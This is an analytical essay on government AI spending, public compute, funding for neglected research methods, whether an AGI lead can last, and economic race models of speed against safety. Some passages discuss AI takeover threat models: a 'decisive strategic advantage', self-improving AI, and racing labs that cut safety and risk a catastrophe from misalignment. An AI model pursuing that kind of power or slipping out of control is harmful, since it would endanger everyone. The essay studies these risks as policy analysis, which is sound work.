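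*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examines federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, meaning that the government was legally bound to pay it. That is about 8% of the $91.8 billion the contracts could be worth if agencies used them in full. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, accounts for 98.9% of the potential value. The keyword search will also catch some contracts in which AI is a minor part.

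In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). Biddle obtained over 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that include logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A government customer can evidently influence how a model behaves without being interested in how it works.

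The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, says relying on one model was a mistake and the priority now is to have several (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The alternatives he names, ChatGPT and Grok, are also large language models. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects the Pentagon if one falls behind or withdraws, but not if large language models in general reach a limit.

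The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests a much larger sum, $46 billion, for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", mainly data centres, some of which contractors would own. The four biggest technology companies spend that much on capital projects in about 23 days. The request is part of a $350 billion military package that Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass before Democrats take control of Congress in January (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). But the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee says a bill of that size is "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's plan would move nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, with priority for missile defence, drones and munitions.

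### Europe, China, Britain and computers for academics

| Programme | Money | How firm it is | What it backs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion | A 2025 target that includes private investment | Infrastructure: four or five data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each |
| China's third chip fund | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) | Capital that state shareholders pay in over several years | Infrastructure: chip-making |
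| China's AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Capital that the fund invests over several years | AI companies, mostly mainstream |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million | Built, and fully open since July 2025 | Infrastructure: 5,448 Nvidia chips for researchers |
| Scaling Compute, UK | £42 million | A budget for research teams | Alternative hardware |

The European Union would contribute much less than the headline figure. It would pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, member states would at least match that, and companies would pay the rest. The companies will therefore have a lot of say over what the equipment is used for, and they will probably want to train and run large neural networks.

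China's plans emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI. The government's 2025 "AI Plus" policy aims for AI to reach 70% of several key sectors by 2027. But public money also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, one of the clearest cases of a state backing a rival route to AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, rejects the reliance on ever more data and wants machines that learn many tasks from few examples, guided by something like human values and common sense.

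Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund risky research, runs a programme called Scaling Compute. Through it, ARIA is looking for hardware that could cut the cost of AI computing by a factor of 1,000. If the programme succeeds, it could make unusual designs affordable but would also make ordinary neural networks cheaper. The state has also bought shares in Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's reinforcement-learning company.

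The United States started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2024. Academics can apply through it for time on public supercomputers and for cloud credits, some of which companies donate. Nvidia pledged $30 million of support and Microsoft $20 million in credits. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR lets researchers propose any method, but most of what it offers suits neural networks.

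### A Manhattan Project or a CERN?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It argued that AGI would bring a decisive military and economic advantage, and that China might reach AGI first. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies so they could build without waiting for each annual budget. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

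The commission offered little public evidence that Beijing had such a project of its own. The comparison with the bomb project is also technically weak, because researchers don't agree on what AGI is or how to recognise it. When the army took over the bomb project in 1942, physicists already knew roughly what a bomb would have to do, and a test could show whether it worked. A crash programme might also lead rivals to start their own.

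A government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would also be small next to private spending. At its peak, the project cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which would be roughly $125 billion today. The four biggest technology companies already spend almost six times as much on capital projects. A government programme could still offer things that money doesn't buy, such as priority for electricity, secure sites, or a way to combine the work of competing labs. But merging the labs would remove some of the remaining variety in research approaches. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways to enrich uranium alongside a separate route through plutonium, so a modern version that followed its example would fund rival methods too.

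The Genesis Mission uses AI to do science and spreads its grants across hundreds of teams, while the commission wanted to concentrate resources on building AGI. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* notes that officials still compare Genesis to the Manhattan Project.

The rival proposal is an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. European governments created CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest accelerators alone, and its members share the machines and publish the results. A CERN for AI could give academics a frontier-scale computer, study safety without having to sell anything, and pursue methods that companies neglect. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion. The European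 Commission's RAISE programme, a network for AI in science, began in 2025 with €107 million.

CERN's main tunnel has housed two successive accelerators since the 1980s, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years, so member states would have to agree on huge purchases repeatedly. Particle physics also has little immediate commercial or military value, so governments readily share data about the Higgs boson. They might refuse to share a model that can break into computer networks, and keeping the model secret would defeat much of the laboratory's purpose. A laboratory limited to safety or neglected methods would avoid some of these problems and cost less, but would have less influence over frontier models.

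### Is AGI a pretext?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that companies use the promise of AGI to justify public support for private firms. They say that AGI is close and that a rival will build it if they don't. Anyone who believes this will accept large sacrifices now for enormous benefits later. AI Now says that US administrations of both parties have responded by becoming the industry's "chief enabler", through investment, executive orders and a reluctance to regulate. This mainly benefits the few companies that already own the necessary data and computers.

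AI Now also says that talk of AGI hides how shallow current models are. That claim is harder to defend now that AI has proved major mathematical results. The political argument still holds, because even a technology that works well may not need a subsidy.

Supporters of public spending can reply that national security and science are good reasons in themselves. Even if nobody ever builds AGI, a hospital benefits from a model that finds a new use for an old drug, and an army benefits from better logistics. One can therefore ask whether each programme would be worth the money without AGI. Most Genesis projects could pass this test. The commission's Manhattan Project would fail, because AGI is its whole purpose. The Pentagon's $46 billion request is harder to judge, since a military that uses AI widely needs computers but not necessarily that many.

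But a good reason to want better medicines doesn't show that a government should buy AI from a particular company, or that the company couldn't have paid for the research itself. Companies and other partners have pledged more than $800 million of support to Genesis (Department of Energy, 2026). This saves taxpayers money, but researchers may come to depend on the partners' products.

### Grants for neglected methods

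The OECD essay on the narrowing of AI research recommends that public funders give special attention to methods outside deep learning, and accept that many will fail. A funder could start with small tests that compare how fast methods improve. If each method needed $1 million for three rounds of training and $2 million for staff, a $300 million programme could test 100 methods. The programme couldn't afford to scale up the most successful methods, but good results might attract investors who could.

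There is fairly good evidence from biology that patient grants encourage exploration. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary federal grants. The institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. Its scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often. But the institute's grants were also generous, so the length of the funding may not explain the whole difference.

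Persuading established researchers to change direction is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that US health agencies had to offer a lot of money to move scientists even to slightly different topics. Funding doctoral students may be cheaper, because they have less expertise to abandon. Officials also need expert advice on which neglected methods are promising and which ones researchers dropped for good reason. Most available experts made their careers in deep learning, and the rest have an interest in saying that their own method deserves another chance.

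### Public compute

Shared computers help researchers who have ideas but no hardware. The best evidence that access can widen research comes from a study of laboratory mice. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that made certain patented, genetically engineered mice easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray and colleagues, 2016) compared research on these mice with research on mice that the agreements didn't cover. Easier access led to more research, and especially to more varied lines of research.

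Compute may not have the same effect, because the chips suit neural networks better than other methods. Suppose researchers ask for 5 million chip-hours, 95% of them for neural networks, and the state has 1 million to give. If it shares them in proportion, other methods get 50,000. If it reserves a fifth for other methods, they get 200,000 of the 250,000 they asked for. But some researchers would then relabel ordinary projects as unusual ones, and methods that run badly on these chips would still need different machines. A programme could let applicants exchange chip time for cash to spend on other hardware or on programmers.

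Shared compute may be worth buying even if it only supports more deep learning. Academics could use it to check companies' claims and study questions that companies avoid, which would widen the range of questions being studied, though not the methods.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

With a prize, officials specify a result and let competitors choose the method. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was the fastest to finish a desert course of about 140 miles, but no vehicle got further than eight miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford won $2 million. The contest brought many new people into the field and helped start the self-driving car industry.

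But prizes pay only at the end, so they favour competitors who already have money. A test may also fail to reward the methods its designers hoped for. The private ARC Prize began in 2024 with puzzles that its founders hoped would encourage new ideas beyond large language models. That December, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored up to 87.5% on a version of the test, using far more compute than the contest allowed. A public prize could limit compute, energy or training data to reward methods that need less of them. The OECD essay similarly suggests new benchmarks that expose deep learning's weaknesses, such as its energy use.

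A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, if it meets a specification. It can persuade private investors to pay for developing the product. In the early 1960s, the Minuteman missile and Apollo programmes bought most of America's integrated circuits, which were too expensive for most other customers. The large orders helped manufacturers improve production and cut prices. A health service could likewise promise to buy 10,000 licences for a diagnostic system that gives a checkable reason for every conclusion and runs on an ordinary computer. The specification is difficult to set, because it must be too demanding for the big labs to meet by adapting a product they already have, but realistic enough that someone will try to meet it.

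### Tax changes

Ordinary tax relief for research does little to diversify research because it gives the most to whoever spends the most. A government could instead give more relief for researchers' wages than for compute. Suppose a large-network project spends $800,000 of its $1 million budget on compute and $200,000 on staff, while a cognitive-modelling project does the reverse. A 20% credit on wages would give the first project $40,000 and the second $160,000.

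Taxes can change what companies invent. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that car-industry firms facing higher tax-inclusive fuel prices patented more electric and hybrid technology and less combustion-engine technology. Firms also tended to keep inventing in the field they already knew, so a government may need a stronger incentive to change their direction once they have specialised.

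A tax office can easily measure and tax fuel, but it would struggle to decide whether an AI method counts as neglected. A wage credit avoids that decision, but frontier labs would collect a lot of the money because they also employ many highly paid researchers. Young companies with no profits owe little tax, so the state would have to pay them the credit in cash. The credit would also narrow the tax gap that favours machines over workers.

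## Is there a lasting prize for arriving first?

The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI expected the winner to gain a decisive military and economic advantage. Companies that hurry to build AGI often expect something similar in their markets. The expectation depends on three premises:

- A lead in AGI speeds up the leader's further progress.
- Rivals can't copy the leader's advances in time.
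- The leader can keep the gains.

The first lab to arrive wins a lasting prize only if its lead speeds up its research, competitors can't quickly copy its advances, and it can keep the gains. If competitors can match each advance within a few months, faster research wins the lab little. Even if nobody can copy it, the lab may have to share its gains with customers, suppliers and its government.

### Strategic and economic advantage

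The largest possible prize would be a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages great enough for an actor to take over the world. Sceptics reply that rivals have eroded most earlier technological leads through imitation and investment, and that large organisations are too slow to exploit a lead fully.

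In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when economic forces alone could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if its gains produce further gains, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower cannot realistically close it in time. A leader could gain this advantage without conquest, and whether a much richer country could dominate the others would still depend on institutions, deterrence and its own choices.

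### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leader's capability starts at 100 and grows by 5% a month. A follower starts at 60 and each month closes 20% of the gap that existed at the start of the month.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Gap as a share of the leader's level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 40% |
| 6 | 134.0 | 102.0 | 32.0 | 24% |
| 12 | 179.6 | 142.3 | 37.3 | 21% |
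| 24 | 322.5 | 257.9 | 64.6 | 20% |

If the leader grows at a rate g and the follower closes a share c of the gap, the follower ends up behind by this share of the leader's level:

g ÷ (g + c) = 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 20%

A follower ends up 20% behind the leader, whether it starts further behind or closer. The gap in points shrinks only while the follower is more than g ÷ c, or 25%, behind. After that it grows without limit, but the follower always reaches the leader's current level about four and a half months later.

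In this example, the leader stays ahead but never gets out of the follower's reach. To do so, it would need a growth rate that keeps rising because of its lead, or a way to stop the follower from copying.

### Loops that make a lead grow

Sytsma's model adds ways for a lead to feed on itself. It compares two blocs of countries, and measures the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much hardware they have (h). The gaps are in logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

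change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

If leads fade by themselves, because rivals copy the technology and the leader's market fills up, then λx and λz are negative. A λx of −0.14 would halve a lead in quality in about five years. But wider use of AI yields data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI attracts more use (ρ). The lead grows if this loop is stronger than the fading:

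βρ > λxλz

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the loop's strength is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the lead fades, eventually halving about every seven years. If they are both 0.3, the loop's strength is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the lead doubles about every seven years.

If hardware is scarce, profit matters more. A richer leader can buy more data centres, which let it use more AI, learn more and become richer still. When investment responds quickly to profit, the lead grows if:

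βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and λh is how fast a lead in hardware fades. If λx and λh are both −0.2, β has to exceed 0.6 when μ is 0.05, but only 0.2 when μ is 0.1. But Sytsma equates a μ of 0.1 with spending about 10% of national output on AI infrastructure, as a country might in a major war. The four biggest technology companies' capital spending in 2026 is about 2.3% of US output, which corresponds to a μ of 0.023. At that level, β would have to exceed 1.5, and Sytsma never sets it higher than 1.

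Finally, λx may be positive, which means better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. If so, a lead always grows in this model, however weak the other loops are.

Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 21% of them. In 51%, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28%, the gap was growing, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

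These percentages depend on the simulations' assumptions and should not be read as odds. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations had self-improving AI, and therefore a growing lead, by assumption. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 without self-improving AI, only 82 produced such a gap, mainly because of reinvested profit in 80 cases and the loop between use and data in two.

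The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess about how much rivals would copy. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, then assumes that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed after rivals imitated it. Someone who thinks rivals would copy nearly everything would choose a much lower limit. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under control.

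### How quickly rivals have caught up

Open-weight models give the best public evidence on copying because anyone can download and test them. In spring 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

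The newest measurement is close to these. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open model on 3 December had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, but the lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On these figures, the United States leads China by no more than about three months in publicly available models.

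It is less clear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking than how large it is now. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on the day of Raschka's measurement. The title was partly a joke, since Dborin also averaged the gap over 18 tests and found it flat at just under five months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed lab makes a breakthrough and the others then work out how it was done, sometimes by training on the leader's output. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many people regard as the first reliable model for long independent tasks.

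The lag also depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking. All these figures may understate the lag in ordinary work, because developers can train their models on exercises that closely resemble public tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on tests they selected, yet they prefer Fable for their daily work.

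Competitors catch up too quickly for a company to profit from one advance for years. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

### How quickly an advance loses its price

Competitors can also take away the leader's gains by doing the same work for less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

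Costs fall fastest for the newest abilities. 爱范儿 reports from the same research that the cost of matching a new record falls by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of annual declines from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

The average decline, 47% a quarter, leaves little time to profit from a new skill. Suppose a lab earns $100 million from a skill in the first quarter, then has to cut its price in line with costs and sells the same amount each quarter. It will earn about $213 million in total, 72% of it in the first six months. Lower prices usually attract more customers, so the total could be much higher. But the lab can't keep its price high for long, which fits the historical estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value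 they create.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading labs less than they appear to, because the labs' own models are becoming cheaper to run at any given level of ability. According to the newsletter Interconnects, closed models also keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A leader can therefore earn a good income as long as it keeps making advances, but it has to keep paying for them.

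### Changes of leader

The lead among closed models changes often. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led with GPT-5 in August 2025. Google overtook it in November with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI regained the lead in December, Google regained it on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI was ahead again by 5 March. Most of the differences were smaller than the margins of error, so some of these changes may not be real, but no company was steadily widening a lead. On the index Raschka used, Anthropic led in December.

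But only three companies appear in this sequence. There may be a lasting prize for belonging to the leading group, since few others can afford the compute, even if there is none for coming first within that group.

The company that arrives first doesn't always earn the most revenue. OpenAI had an enormous early lead with ChatGPT, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was reporting more revenue. Cloutier and colleagues note that Anthropic hadn't competed for the top scores when reasoning models first appeared. It had concentrated on making Claude good at programming, and its annualized revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since the full release of its programming tool, Claude Code, in May 2025.

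Customers are also paying to use open models on a large scale. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs these models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI was selling to software developers at the end of March. These totals don't track individual customers, so they can't show how many switched suppliers and how many were new or bought from both.

There are signs that RAND's loops exist, but not that they are strong enough to make a lead permanent. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which open developers find harder to collect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, almost 60% of its revenue, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.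 But Anthropic started from behind, so here reinvestment helped a follower catch up.

### If AI does the research

People who believe in a decisive prize can reply that all this evidence comes from a period when humans did most of the research. Once AI can do the research, the leader could put millions of copies of its best model to work on the next one. A lead that used to last four months might then become permanent.

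They can also point out that public models don't show the whole lead. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, and estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, the model behind Fable. If the best closed model in Raschka's comparison had been ready 114 days before its release, and Kimi had been released immediately, the true gap would have been about seven months rather than three. But OpenAI already had a hidden lead of this kind with GPT-4, and rivals kept catching up.

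If research sped up, the same delay would give the leader a larger advantage. Mozilla calculates that closed models, with a lead of 4.4 months, can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. This is because the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long. During those 4.4 months, the leader might find a weapon or a way into its rivals' computers that they couldn't defend against. Rivals would have to copy much faster than they do today to keep the gap in ability from widening.

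AI can already beat human experts at choosing experiments, and OpenAI's researchers hand a lot of work to agents. This is good evidence that AI can speed up research, but weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing or that one lab can keep it to itself.

The copies would also have to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report arguing that this could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers. If 80% of a project can be split among any number of workers but the other 20% has to be done one step at a time, even an unlimited workforce can finish it only five times faster. Many AI experiments also need large amounts of compute, which extra researchers don't provide.

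Followers can automate their research too. If open models stay about three months behind, a rival can soon run AI researchers nearly as good as the leader's, at a rapidly falling cost. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro during 2026, even though the leading labs were using AI heavily in their research. A runaway lead from self-improvement isn't yet visible in public models.

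A follower may realize too late that the leader is pulling away. In Sytsma's simulations, self-improving AI took about ten years on average to produce a hundredfold gap in income. Yet if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer before restricting the leader's access to chips and infrastructure, moderate restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6% of cases, compared with 68% without self-improving AI. Even a government that thinks a runaway lead is unlikely may therefore want to act before it has proof.

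## What does the hope of being first do to speed and safety?

Labs that expect a lasting prize for being first have a reason to hurry, even if the prize turns out not to exist. Economists study this with race models, in which competitors choose how fast to develop a technology and the first to succeed wins a prize. In most of these models, labs move faster and accept more risk than they would if they decided together. The size of the effect depends on inputs that are largely guesses, but much of what the labs said and did in 2026 fits the models.

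### Why rivals overspend

The simplest race models are about patents. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), the economist Glenn Loury imagined firms competing for a patent worth V. A firm spends x at the start, which buys it a success rate h, roughly its chance of finishing in a given year. Its rivals have a combined success rate H, and it discounts future money at a yearly rate r. Its expected profit is:

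V × h ÷ (r + h + H) − x

The firm's chance of beating its rivals is h ÷ (h + H). Adding r to the bottom of the fraction allows for the wait before anyone gets the money.

Suppose two labs compete for $100 billion, r is 0.1, and a success rate of h costs $100 billion × h². If they set their spending together, each would spend $4 billion for a success rate of 0.2. One of them would win after two and a half years on average, and each lab's expected profit would be $36 billion. But if one lab spent $9 billion instead, its expected profit would rise to $41 billion and its rival's would fall to $29 billion. The rival would then raise its spending, and both would end up spending about $12.3 billion. One of them would win after about 17 months on average, and each lab's expected profit would be $31.5 billion. A lab that speeds up brings the prize closer, but it also takes part of its rival's chance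 of winning, which adds nothing to their combined profit.

Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980). Their firms pay x every year until somebody wins:

(V × h − x) ÷ (r + h + H)

In Loury's model, each firm spends less when more rivals join, but some firm still wins the prize sooner. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends more, because extra rivals shorten the time it expects to keep paying.

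This kind of hurry may be good for everyone else. If innovators usually keep only a small part of the value they create, customers could gain far more from an early invention than the firms lose by overspending. But neither model includes the possibility that rushing makes an invention harmful.

### Cutting safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added that possibility in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

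If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. Call the lead Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. It will prefer that to letting the leader win if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is the same as saying that s is greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, safety is 20% and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep safety at 40%.

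Extra teams make a close runner-up more likely. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (n × e). The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

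The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' strength. A team that discovers it is weak can only win by cutting safety. In this example, all of the added danger comes from teams learning their own strength. Learning their rivals' strength doesn't change the danger on average, because a leader becomes less careful if its rival is close and more careful if its rival is far behind.

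The percentages mean little, since the model assumes that a team with no safety precautions always causes a disaster. The effect of enmity is more useful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that firms may prefer losing to a rival over a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage or if a disaster would damage the wider economy they depend on. Labs that would share in the winner's profits would also have less reason to neglect safety.

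### The same resources in more hands

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and staff. A firm that puts more of its resources into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but has less left for safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe, even though the industry's total resources haven't grown.

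If there are enough firms, they race even when each expects to lose money. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of going well and earning its maker $100 billion, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $150 billion. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose $25 billion by building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $75 billion. If it joins and has an even chance of beating the rival, it expects to lose only $50 billion.

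In the example, the catastrophe costs the firm $75 billion on average whether or not it joins the race, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that a greater danger won't slow a race already under way. Joining would still be $25 billion better for the firm if the catastrophe cost ten times as much.

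The cancellation holds only if the firm's own entry adds nothing to the danger. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 60%, the firm would still join when a catastrophe cost it $150 billion, since it would expect to lose $70 billion rather than $75 billion. But if a catastrophe cost it $1.5 trillion, the firm would stay out, since joining would raise its expected loss from $750 billion to $880 billion. Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, but followers have caught up quickly so far. In a RAND model that Tan discusses, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025), two sides choose before the race starts. Mutual restraint is stable in that model if the harm from misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, exceeds the advantage of being first.

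Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that restricting compute can backfire. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but raises it when there are many. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that a government could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. That would conflict with the usual aim of competition policy, and it would leave fewer organisations to try different research methods.

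### Eighteen months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed share of its compute into making models more capable and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. When three labs race in this model, each puts 50% into capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that was best for all three together, the takeoff would last 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

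The labs hurry partly because they are competing for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but a lab deciding whether to speed up considers only its own third of the loss.

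Gan combines the contest and the shared hazard in a hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. If a common rule slows all the labs together, none falls behind the others, so a month of delay only has to reduce the danger by r, or 0.25%, to be worthwhile.

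Labs that do less research don't finish as late as one might expect, because they keep installing chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research speeds up only with the square root of compute. A lab that uses x% of its compute for capability research therefore finishes after T months, where:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √(50 ÷ x) × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1)

If the lab halves its share to 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.586. T is then 12 × log₂(3.586), or 22.1 months, so halving the research delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months.

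Gan's common rule is almost a ban on capability research, because the labs would have to cut that research to 0.06% of their compute to stretch the takeoff to 69 months. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best share for capability research would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model. He takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and they are judgements about a scenario. He also assumes that racing labs use half their compute for research, then sets the strength of the competition so that they choose to. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real labs hurry.

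The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. At a 75% risk, the contest explains about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. At a 25% risk, it explains 44%, less than the shared hazard does. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%, though a takeoff at full speed is probably riskier than what the respondents had in mind. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would make 50% the labs' best choice.

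Gan finds that labs would stop racing if they published every capability finding immediately. A lab that did more research would advance all labs equally and gain no head start. Its share of the added danger would equal its share of the benefit, so it would have the same reasons to slow down as the industry as a whole. Real labs publish late and withhold some results, which restores some of the incentive to race. Foreign rivals can also read whatever they publish.

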